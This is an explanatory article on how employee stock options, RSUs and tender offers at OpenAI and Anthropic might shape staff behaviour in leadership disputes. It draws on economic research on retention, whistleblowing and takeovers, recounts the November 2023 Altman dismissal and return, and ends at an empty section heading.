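# How employee shares and expected payouts affect disputes over the control of AI labs

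## How are staff at AI labs paid in shares, and who governs the labs?

Employees of the leading artificial intelligence companies receive much of their pay as equity, either an ownership stake in the company or a contractual claim that tracks its value. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a few years of growth have made some of these holdings worth far more than the salaries that came with them. The same employees sometimes have to take sides over who runs the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after what TIME described as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, "who held valuable equity in the company". It is hard to tell whether the equity influenced the staff, and any answer depends on what they own, when they can turn it into cash,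 and who can overrule the executives whose decisions affect its value.

### Options, restricted stock units and profit participation units

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at an exercise price, which the company fixes on the day it grants the option. If the exercise price is $2 and the share is later worth $50, the holder can buy it for $2 and gain $48. If the share falls to $1, the holder can choose not to buy and loses nothing. An option therefore pays only for growth after the grant, so an employee's gain depends heavily on when they joined.

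How much Anthropic employees gain from their share options depends heavily on when they joined. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report on the company's initial public offering (IPO, its first sale of shares on a public market), gives an average exercise price of 52 cents for options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year. The average for 2024 grants was $1.30. Shares now sell for $83 or more, so the difference between those exercise prices has little direct effect on an employee's gain. The low share price matters more because it lets a company grant many options for a modest grant value. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should end up better off than people who took very senior roles just before the listing.

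Staff outside research also received options. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year. It described equity, which came on top of the salary, as "a major component of the total compensation".

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met, usually that the employee has worked for a set time. It has no exercise price, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls after the grant. Anthropic had 1.77 billion shares tied to outstanding options and 1.03 billion tied to RSUs on September 30, 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026).

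For years, OpenAI used a third instrument, the profit participation unit (PPU). Its for-profit arm, which was controlled by a nonprofit, limited investors' returns and gave staff claims on the company's future profits instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so a PPU's cash value depended on what an outside investor would pay for it. In practice, holding PPUs was much like holding shares in any other fast-growing private company. OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary stock when it restructured in 2025.

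### Vesting

Staff earn their grants over time, on a schedule called vesting. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 when he joined in 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that a quarter vested after one year and the rest vests monthly over the following three years. At the end of 2025 he could exercise about 5.8 million of them and had about 8.2 million still to earn. An employee who resigns ordinarily forfeits whatever has not vested. On a schedule like Rao's, an employee would leave with nothing after eleven months and with half the grant after two years.

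Most of Anthropic's RSUs require four years of service, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that they also depended on the IPO's registration statement taking effect. This filing permits a company to sell shares to the public. Before November 2026, an employee could therefore have completed the required service and still not have received any shares from these RSUs.

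According to its accounts, Anthropic would have immediately recorded a $2.9 billion expense for restricted stock units (RSUs) if the offering had closed on June 30, 2026. This was pay for work staff had already done, but it depended on the listing. The shares themselves would have been worth more than $2.9 billion, because accounting rules value an award at its grant date and the share price had risen steeply since many of the grants.

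### How a tender offer works

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange and the company generally restricts by contract who can buy them. Liquidity, the ability to turn shares into cash, usually comes through a tender offer, in which investors or the company offer to buy shares from many holders at one set price.

The company first arranges the money to buy employees' shares. Anthropic lined up $5 billion to $6 billion from outside investors for its sale in early 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. In 2025, it bought the shares back itself.

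The share price in a tender offer generally comes from the latest funding round, and staff do not bargain over it. Anthropic's 2026 tender used the valuation that investors were then negotiating for a new round, and The Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation* noted that the figure could still change with the round. The tender and the round had the same price per share, $25.91, although press reports gave a valuation of $350 billion for the tender and $380 billion for the round. The higher figure includes the $30 billion of new cash from the round.

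The 2026 offer was open to current and former employees with at least twelve months at the company. The 2025 buyback required two years of service. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, each person could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. Anyone with more than $10 million in shares could therefore sell less than 20 per cent, and a holder with $20 million could sell only 10 per cent.

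Holders then decide whether to sell, which determines the tender's final size. Anthropic's tender closed in April 2026 with sales of about $4.66 billion, somewhat less than the buyers had available. Some holders presumably preferred to wait for a higher price, though limits on individual sales could also explain the shortfall.

A sale of employee shares can fall through at any point before it closes. The buyer normally reserves the right to withdraw the offer if certain conditions, set out in the offer document, are not met. A private company can also decline to hold a sale, or block one by refusing to approve the transfers. Employees can turn down an offer but have no general right to demand one. This is why a pending tender offer at OpenAI in November 2023 became part of the argument over Altman's return.

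Engineers at Google or Meta also receive RSUs, but theirs vest into publicly traded shares, which they can sell through a broker without their employer having to find a buyer or agree to the sale. Large technology companies do typically impose blackout periods, when staff may not trade, as Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* points out. If the board dismissed the chief executive, the share price might drop, but the shares would still have a market, whereas at a private company the same dismissal could scare off the only buyer. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, though its staff may at first sell only in stages.

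### How much the shares are worth

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial data that the Wall Street Journal saw and The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* summarised. That is about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid in the year before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. For about 4,000 employees, it comes to roughly $6 billion, or 46 per cent of OpenAI's projected revenue for the year, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies before they went public.

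The best-known figure for Anthropic is the paper gain on its outstanding options. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Drawing on it, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the options had an "aggregate intrinsic value" of $98.2 billion on June 30, 2026. This is the estimated value of a share minus the exercise price, added up over every option. Options that had already vested accounted for $50.1 billion. Three months after June 30, the paper gain had reached $119 billion, with about $73 billion of it vested, according to The Business Times.

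OpenAI's $6 billion is one year's pay, while Anthropic's $98 billion is the growth over several years in the value of options that staff have not yet exercised, so the two figures can't be used to compare pay. Anthropic's reported cost of stock pay for 2025 was only $1.2 billion, but that excluded RSUs, which the company did not have to count while the IPO was still uncertain.

### Share prices and a worked example

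Before the listing, different sources gave different values for an Anthropic share. Protos (2026) compiled the prices from the company's funding rounds, adjusted for a ten-for-one split on September 17, 2026. Investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025, $14.10 in September 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May 2026.

Protos also estimated how much Anthropic's board thought a share was worth on September 30. The company had booked a $2 billion expense for shares it owed to charity, then settled the debt with about 28 million shares. That implies $71.43 per share, or between $69.52 and $73.35 allowing for rounding. The estimate looks sound when checked against the option figures. A gain of $119 billion on 1.77 billion options is about $67 per option, and adding the average exercise price of $2.91 gives a share price of about $70. On October 9, Nasdaq Private Market, a venue for trading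 private shares, indicated a price of $85.10. The board's figure is lower because it includes a discount for shares that could not yet be traded freely. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reported that Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 in November.

A hypothetical employee joined on March 1, 2024, with 100,000 options. Her exercise price is $1.30, the average for that year, and she vests on the same schedule as Rao.

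| Date | Share price | Paper gain on all 100,000 options | Options vested | Paper gain on vested options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $431,000 | 25,000 | $108,000 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $1,280,000 | 37,500 | $480,000 |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $2,461,000 | 47,917 | $1,179,000 |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $5,760,000 | 54,167 | $3,120,000 |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $83.00 | $8,170,000 | 66,667 | $5,447,000 |

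The share price rose about fifteenfold over these twenty months. Her paper gain on the whole grant rose nineteenfold because the exercise price didn't change. The gain on her vested options rose about fiftyfold because more of them also vested during that time. At the end of the period, a third of the grant still depended on her staying.

She could not have spent most of these sums on the dates in the table. The 2025 buyback paid the March 2025 price, but she could not take part because she had not yet worked at Anthropic for two years. The April 2026 tender, at $25.91, was her first chance to sell. Nobody made a general offer to staff at $58.90. Exercising all her options would also cost her $130,000 and can create a tax bill before she has sold anything.

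At the IPO, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day. If that applies to her vested options, and she had sold none before, she could sell 6,667 shares for a gain of about $545,000 at the IPO price of $83. If tax takes 45 per cent (a round guess, since the rate depends on where she lives and her other income), she keeps about $300,000, which is less than 4 per cent of the $8.17 million in the table. The shares opened at $111.50, according to NDTV Profit, which would raise both figures but still leave the first a small fraction of the second.

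### What the averages hide

NDTV Profit valued all of Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs at $83 each and divided the total, $232.5 billion, by 5,300 employees. The result was nearly $44 million per employee, though NDTV Profit warned that this is not what each person stands to receive. The calculation ignores the exercise price, but subtracting it would reduce the total by only about $5 billion. A bigger problem is that more than a third of the shares come from RSUs that staff had not yet earned through service. The calculation also divides the total among current employees only, although some of the options may belong to people who have left.

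The largest problem is that holdings are uneven. Rao still had about 13.9 million options at the end of 2025, roughly forty times the average holding per current employee in September 2026. Newcomers are at the low end. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for less than two years and could not have finished a four-year vesting schedule.

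The prospectus does not show how the equity is divided among staff, so outsiders have had to estimate it. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, assuming the company is worth $1.35 trillion. Hill estimates that 598 employees other than the founders will hold at least $100 million. Reuters could not verify either number, and both depend on guesses about who received what and who has already sold. If Sacra is roughly right, nearly half the workforce would have less than $1 million vested, even if all 2,800 still worked at Anthropic. An average of $44 million describes neither these employees nor the 598, and the two groups might see a dispute over the company's leadership very differently.

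### Who can overrule the executives

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose different structures, reasoning that a company building powerful AI should be able to put safety ahead of profit.

During the 2023 dispute, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors and did not answer to them, so they could dismiss Altman without asking anyone who held equity. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint that company's directors.

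A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic has been one since its founding in 2021. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this makes it harder for shareholders to sue if the board puts safety ahead of profit. But he said it gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected the mission.

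In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company and elect part of its board. The trust chose one of five directors in May 2024, and its share was due to rise to three of five that November. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as confirming that directors elected through the trust make up a majority of the board. The seven founders, meanwhile, jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

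## Why might shares change what an employee does in a dispute?

At Anthropic the founders and trustees hold most of the formal power, and at OpenAI in 2023 the nonprofit's board held it. Employees' shares therefore affect a dispute mainly by influencing whether employees sign a letter, threaten to resign, go to a regulator, or keep quiet. Equity could influence those choices in at least five ways, and some of these effects oppose each other. Economists have studied most of these in ordinary companies, usually ones where staff held far less equity than staff at AI labs do.

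### A shared interest in the share price

An employee who owns shares gains when the company becomes more valuable. If she thinks investors value the company highly because of its chief executive, she has a financial reason to want him to stay.

The usual objection is that one employee has little effect on the share price. In a company that 1,000 employees own equally, someone whose extra effort creates $10,000 of value receives $10. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested whether such an incentive could explain why companies grant options to employees below the top ranks. They used a survey of firms with broad option plans, the filings of 1,000 randomly chosen public companies, and a US government survey of 1,437 workplaces, all from around 1999. From the first survey, they worked out what a middle manager's job would have to be like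 for the grants to make sense as a way to encourage effort.

The grants made no sense as a way to make employees work harder. Options expose an employee to risk, and she wants extra pay for bearing it. At many firms, that extra pay came out several orders of magnitude larger than the cost to employees of the additional effort the options would bring. Oyer and Schaefer had written in a 2001 draft that, below the highest executives, options have trivial incentive effects in any firm with about ten or more workers.

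They allowed that options can still work as an incentive when an employee's action has a very large effect on the company's value, requires very little of her, and is hard for the employer to observe. A staff letter during a leadership crisis meets the first two conditions, at least if enough people sign. It fails the third because the employer can see who signed. But that condition explains why an employer would use options instead of rewarding the action directly, and it matters less to an employee deciding whether she would gain by signing. A result about everyday effort therefore doesn't rule out shares affecting what employees do in a crisis.

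The amounts were also tiny compared with those at AI labs. Workplaces that granted options in 1999 gave each employee an average of $3,331 worth, valued with the Black-Scholes formula. OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million in 2025 is about 450 times that.

Other research suggests that ordinary employees respond to the share price. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), by Kip Holderness, Adrienna Huffman and Melissa Lewis-Western, summarises their study of options held by non-executives. When grants of these options rose, companies did more to make their results look better through business decisions such as overproducing goods or offering customers overly lenient credit. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has less room to leave the effort to others, and weaker where the board was more independent.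 This is a correlation, but a shared interest in the share price would produce the same pattern.

The studies disagree partly because they define ordinary employees differently. Two earlier studies, which included everyone outside the five best-paid executives, concluded that companies grant options partly as an incentive. Oyer and Schaefer tried to exclude the next layer of senior managers, who often receive very large grants. Similarly, at an AI lab, a senior researcher with $50 million in shares may respond to the share price even if a recent hire does not.

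### The cost of leaving unvested shares

The hypothetical Anthropic employee with 100,000 options still had about $2.7 million in unvested paper gains at the IPO price. Her remaining options would vest over the next sixteen months, so each month she stayed was worth about $170,000 on top of her salary. She could disagree with management and stay, but if she resigned in protest, she would lose the options that had not yet vested.

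Oyer and Schaefer found that the wish to retain employees explains broad option grants much better than the wish to motivate them. If the market salary for a middle manager moves by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years, a company may find it cheaper to grant options than to keep adjusting pay. Share prices and outside job offers often rise together, so an employee would forfeit more by leaving when rivals are offering her more. Broad plans were also more common at small firms, firms with volatile share prices, and firms with negative cash flow. These findings are evidence about why employers grant options, but studies of who leaves after a stock market listing test more directly whether options keep employees from leaving.

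Unvested shares make it costly for one employee to quit, unless a rival employer offers to replace what she would lose. Such an offer makes a threat to leave credible, especially if it is open to everyone. The same shares can therefore keep a lone critic from quitting but do little to stop a large group from threatening to leave together.

Oyer and Schaefer also found support for a different explanation of loyalty, which they call sorting: options appeal most to people who already believe in the company. By their estimate, a somewhat risk-averse employee who expects the shares to rise about 25 per cent a year would prefer the typical package of salary and options to an all-cash package that costs the employer the same. A company that pays in options will therefore tend to hire optimists. If they later support the chief executive in a dispute, the equity may have selected loyal people without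 making anyone more loyal. A correlation between large holdings and support for management would not be enough to distinguish these explanations.

### The freedom that cash gives

Once an employee has sold her shares, the money is hers whatever happens to the company. Someone with $2 million in the bank can live without a salary for years, so losing her job for speaking out would hurt less. This should make her more independent, whereas unvested shares have the opposite effect.

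A tender offer usually has both effects on the same person. Under the limits on Anthropic's 2025 buyback, an employee with $10 million in shares could sell $2 million and would still hold the other $8 million. Whether the sale made her bolder would depend on how much she valued the safety of $2 million in cash compared with the chance of keeping the remaining $8 million.

There is little direct evidence on whether shares change what an employee does in a dispute. The closest evidence comes from research on people who expose fraud, to whom the law sometimes offers money for speaking up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that were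 exposed by someone other than the company's management or board, more than auditors, regulators or journalists did.

In a study of corporate fraud by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies bill the US government, and an employee who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. The gap remained when the study allowed for how heavily the state regulates an industry and how hierarchical its companies are, and healthcare did not attract more frivolous suits.

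The healthcare result shows that a large enough sum can get people to accept serious damage to their careers, but those employees received the money only if they spoke. Cash from a share sale makes career damage easier to bear but doesn't reward speaking, and an employee who has just become rich may retire instead. The healthcare result therefore makes it plausible that share money frees employees to speak, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that effect.

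### Siding with managers in a fight for control

Employees sometimes defend their managers against outsiders even when the outsiders would raise the share price. *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) explains why with a mathematical model. In the model, the manager owns little of the company and enjoys running it, while a hostile bidder would own a large part.

An employee in the model works hard only if the pay she risks by slacking outweighs the effort:

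*q*(*w* − *w*₀) ≥ *c*

Here *q* is the chance that someone checks her work, *w* is her wage, *w*₀ is what she could earn elsewhere, and *c* is what the effort costs her. The lowest wage that gets her to make the effort is *w*₀ + *c*/*q*, so an employer who checks less has to pay more.

Suppose working hard costs an employee the equivalent of $5,000. To induce that effort, a manager who checks one employee in four must pay $20,000 above the outside wage, while one who checks every second employee must pay only $10,000 above it. For a manager with 1 per cent of the shares, checking more often is worth $100 per employee, and he may well prefer to avoid the trouble. For a bidder with half the shares, it is worth $5,000 per employee, so he will do it. The staff therefore want the manager to stay, and they can trust him to keep paying the higher wage because he would rather do fewer checks.

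Employees who own shares can act on this preference by making a takeover unprofitable. If the bidder needs their shares to gain control, the employees will sell only at a price that also makes up for their pay cut. Suppose the employees own 20 per cent of the shares and the bidder already owns 10 per cent. He must pay the employees a premium of $8,000 each, but he gains only $1,000 per employee on the shares he already holds. He makes nothing on the rest because other shareholders demand the full post-takeover price, so he does not bid. This depends on the employees acting as one seller.

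Companies have used employee ownership plans to resist takeovers, as Polaroid did against Shamrock Holdings in the 1980s and Gucci did against LVMH in 1999. But companies can also resist a bid without employee shares. When Krupp-Hoesch announced a hostile bid for its fellow German steelmaker Thyssen in 1997, Thyssen's managers warned that thousands of jobs were at risk. Unions, politicians and the press joined the protest. Krupp then withdrew the bid and negotiated a friendly deal.

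In work published in 2006, Joshua Rauh used data on American retirement plans, many of which hold the employer's own shares, to test whether managers encourage employee ownership as a takeover defence. If they do, he reasoned, they should need less of it once the law provides another defence. In the mid-1990s, Delaware's courts confirmed that companies could use the poison pill, which dilutes a hostile bidder by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Employee ownership then fell at companies incorporated in Delaware. Pagano and Volpin, citing Rauh's 2003 draft and its thirteen years of data, put the fall at 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. They also report his estimate that each additional per cent of a company held by employees lowers the chance of a takeover by up to 2 percentage points.

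This evidence is stronger than a simple correlation because it relies on a change in the law, which no single company's relations with its staff caused. It is better evidence of what managers want from employee shareholders than of why those employees keep their shares.

Later research mostly supports the idea that employee shareholders ally with managers. Park found in *Company Stock in Defined Contribution Plans* that management's proposals win more votes where employees' retirement plans hold more of the company. Masulis, Wang and Xie found in *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* that large employee voting rights entrench managers and let them make acquisitions that destroy value. The employees' support depended on the managers treating them well.

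The alliance between managers and employees could be stronger at an AI lab than in Pagano and Volpin's model. In that model, employees protect their wages at the expense of the share price. Lab staff who fear that removing the chief executive would wreck the company have both their pay and their shares to protect.

### Reluctance to report wrongdoing

An employee who exposes a fraud usually lowers the value of her own shares. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent, after adjusting for market movements, in the two days around the news. A fall of that size would reduce a $2 million holding by $400,000.

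In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether stock options keep employees quiet. They started from 784 shareholder lawsuits alleging false financial reports at 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011. The alleged misreporting covered 1,243 company-years. They compared these companies with every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

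Posner (2016) gives the main averages, measured as options granted to ordinary employees as a share of all the company's stock:

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of the misreporting to its discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Companies without allegations | 1.62% |
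| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether employees stay silent. Companies that avoided a whistleblower had granted 78 per cent more options than companies that had one. Their employees also held more options from earlier grants, covering 6.14 per cent of the company's stock compared with 3.47 per cent at the other companies.

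It is less clear how many more options accused companies granted than companies that faced no allegations. The averages imply 54 per cent more, but Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, gives the difference as 14 per cent, probably after allowing for other differences between the companies. Morris also notes that only about a tenth of the accused companies had a whistleblower, so the 1.37 per cent average rests on several dozen firms. The sample also contains only companies that someone caught, so it would miss any where options silenced everyone.

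Call and colleagues claim that managers grant options to discourage employees from reporting fraud, and that employees with more options report it less. Either could be true without the other. Growing companies might both grant more options and misstate their accounts more, without meaning to keep employees quiet. Options might also attract optimists, as Oyer and Schaefer found, and optimists may be slower to suspect fraud. Many ordinary employees would never have seen the false accounts.

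Call and colleagues concede that their evidence is "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published critique, agrees and calls the results puzzling in several respects. Rajgopal went further in a press release, which Athens CEO ran as *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). He said the research showed that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can reduce reporting, but the data cannot establish that causal claim.

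Owning shares could also make employees keener to report fraud, since stopping it early protects the company's long-run value. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument and the opposite one. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this effect. When they reclassified employees at companies with large average option holdings as investors with money at risk, investors still did not stand out as exposers of fraud. But "large" meant more than $6,699 per employee, so the test is weak evidence about people with millions at stake.

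### Why a crowd signs when one person would not

Employees who speak out alone risk retaliation. Among the employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers hid their identity. But a company cannot dismiss most of its staff and carry on working, so each new signature on a petition makes it safer for the next employee to sign.

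The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this process in 1978 with what he called a threshold model. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he or she will. Take a company of 100 employees and a petition:

- 5 will sign whatever anyone else does.
- 15 will sign once 5 others have.
- 30 will sign once 20 others have.
- 40 will sign once 50 others have.
- 10 will never sign.

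Suppose the first 5 signatures on a petition lead 15 more people to sign, which makes 20. Those 20 lead another 30 to sign, and those 50 lead another 40, so the petition ends with 90 names. If the group of 15 needed to see 6 signatures instead of 5 before signing, the petition would stop at 5 names, although everyone's opinion of the dispute would be almost the same.

Money can greatly affect the outcome here while changing few minds. If a pending share sale persuades just one of those 15 to sign after 5 others, that person becomes the sixth signer, the remaining 14 follow, and the total again reaches 90. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of conviction. Only 5 of the 90 would have signed alone, and 40 waited until half the company had signed. The same caution applies to the letter that most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023.

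The pressure can reverse late in the process. Once 90 of 100 employees have signed, the 10 who haven't stand out, and they may have to explain themselves to colleagues and to a returning chief executive.

The model works the same way for a petition against management. Employees with shares have a reason to lower their thresholds if the petition might raise the share price, and to wait for more signatures if it might reduce the price. A safety petition could fail with 5 signatures in a company where 90 people would have signed under slightly different conditions.

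### What a $2 million sale does to one decision

Suppose an employee can sell her shares for $2 million next month if the sale survives a leadership dispute. If the sale collapses, she keeps the shares but values them at only $500,000, because another buyer may not appear for years. Saving the sale is therefore worth $1.5 million to her before tax. A petition to reinstate the chief executive would make the sale more likely. But she thinks that if she signs and the petition fails, the company might punish her, costing her $300,000 in lost pay and unvested shares.

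Her financial gain from signing is:

(rise in the chance of the sale because she signs) × $1.5 million − (chance of punishment) × $300,000

All the probabilities below are invented, and the effect of her signature in the middle row is generous.

| When she decides | Chance of the sale if she stays silent | Chance if she signs | Gain through the sale | Expected cost of punishment | Net gain from signing |
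|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few have signed | 20% | 20.1% | $1,500 | $6,000 (2% risk) | −$4,500 |
| The petition is near a tipping point | 50% | 51% | $15,000 | $1,500 (0.5% risk) | $13,500 |
| Nearly everyone has signed | 90% | 90.01% | $150 | $0 | $150 |

As the chance of the sale rises from 20 to 90 per cent, the expected value of her shares grows from $800,000 to $1.85 million. That gain of more than $1 million gives her a reason to hope that the petition succeeds. She has far less incentive to sign it, because her signature alone has little effect on the outcome. That incentive is largest near the tipping point, where her name might lead others to sign.

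People do not always calculate this way. She might reason that the petition will fail if everyone like her stays out, and so treat signing as a group decision. The whole $1.05 million then seems to depend on whether the group signs. If the shares are most of what she owns, she may also care about the sale more than the averages imply. An employee who already has $20 million in the bank would feel the same loss much less.

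Money changes her decision only when she is close to indifferent about the dispute, or when it outweighs a preference for the opposite choice. If she believes the board treated the chief executive unfairly, she would sign anyway, and the sale only reinforces her choice. If she thinks the board was probably right but would sign against that judgement for $5,000, the $13,500 she stands to gain near the tipping point is enough to make her sign. If it would take $100,000, she stays silent.

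An outsider who sees her name on the petition cannot tell whether she would have signed without the money. A better test would compare employees who could sell with similar colleagues who could not, such as people who had joined too recently to qualify. Actions against financial interest also help show what employees care about. Suppose the petition instead asked the company to delay a product for safety reasons, and her signature would cut the chance of the sale from 51 to 50 per cent. If the risk of punishment were the same, signing would cost her $16,500. If she still signed, the delay would have to be worth at least that much to her.

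### From fraud and takeovers to safety

The studies of ordinary companies probably understate how much money is at stake for staff at AI labs. If the share price falls 20 per cent, an employee with $6,699 in options loses around $1,300, or somewhat more because options fall faster than shares. Few people would cover up a crime to avoid that loss. Losing $400,000 on a $2 million holding would be a stronger motive, but none of the studies here covered ordinary employees with that much to lose.

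Fraud is usually clearer than a dispute about safety, however. False accounts are illegal, and an employee who finds them can take documents to an agency that may pay her. But people at an AI lab can look at the same test results and honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. An employee who doesn't object to a release may be protecting her shares, or she may agree with management. Her silence is therefore weaker evidence of a financial motive than silence about a fraud she knew of.

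In Pagano and Volpin's model of takeovers, the bidder wants to cut pay, so employees have an obvious reason to resist. A board that removes a chief executive over safety may have no such plans. Staff might still fear for their jobs and shares, depending on what they expect the board to do next, but the board could reduce that fear by explaining itself or guaranteeing a share sale. Masulis, Wang and Xie find that employees' support depends on good treatment, which suggests that staff would not back a chief executive just for making them rich.

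The biggest difference between a fraud and a safety failure may be when they affect the share price. Exposing a fraud lowers the price within days. A safety failure could also destroy the company's value, which gives shareholders a financial reason to want caution, but it may come years after the decision that caused it. An employee who can sell everything next month has much less money at risk from a disaster in five years than one who must hold her shares until then.

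## Did the pending share sale bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, staff were weeks away from a chance to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. More than nine in ten of them signed a letter demanding his return, and the sale resumed once he was back. The money gave staff a strong reason to want him back, and at least one employee told a reporter so. But staff could also have signed out of loyalty, anger at the board or fear for their jobs, and nobody appears to have published data that could distinguish these motives.

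### From the dismissal to the return

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. These three were independent directors and held no equity in OpenAI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*.

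At noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the independent directors told Altman that they had dismissed him. Their public statement gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had only 10 to 15 minutes' warning, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

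At a staff meeting that afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript reported by The Information. By Friday night Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign.

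On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. At about the same time, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

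Talks about Altman's return continued over the weekend without success. On Sunday the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear promised to investigate Altman's dismissal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

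In a letter on Monday, staff demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and threatened to follow them to Microsoft otherwise. Sutskever signed too, although he was on the board. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### How many people signed

Published counts of the employees threatening to quit differ mostly because reporters took them at different times. On Monday, November 20, early reports put the total above 500. Fortune (2023) compared this with a workforce of about 700, while Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* put the workforce at roughly 770. Vance, Ludlow and Savov counted about 600 the same day in Bloomberg's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. Another Fortune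 (2023) report from that Monday put the count at more than 700 of 770 employees.

Some later accounts put the final total at about 740. An automated summary of an article in The Verge, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, gives more than 750, but without a date or source. The safest figure is therefore more than 700 of about 770 on Monday, or at least 91 per cent. A total of 740 would be 96 per cent.

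The number of signatures rose by about 200 within a day, possibly because some people were waiting for others to sign first. Some of the later signers may also have been asleep when the letter first went around. It mentions Microsoft's job offer, which Nadella announced late on Sunday, so the first 500 people probably signed overnight or early in the morning.

### The $86 billion tender offer

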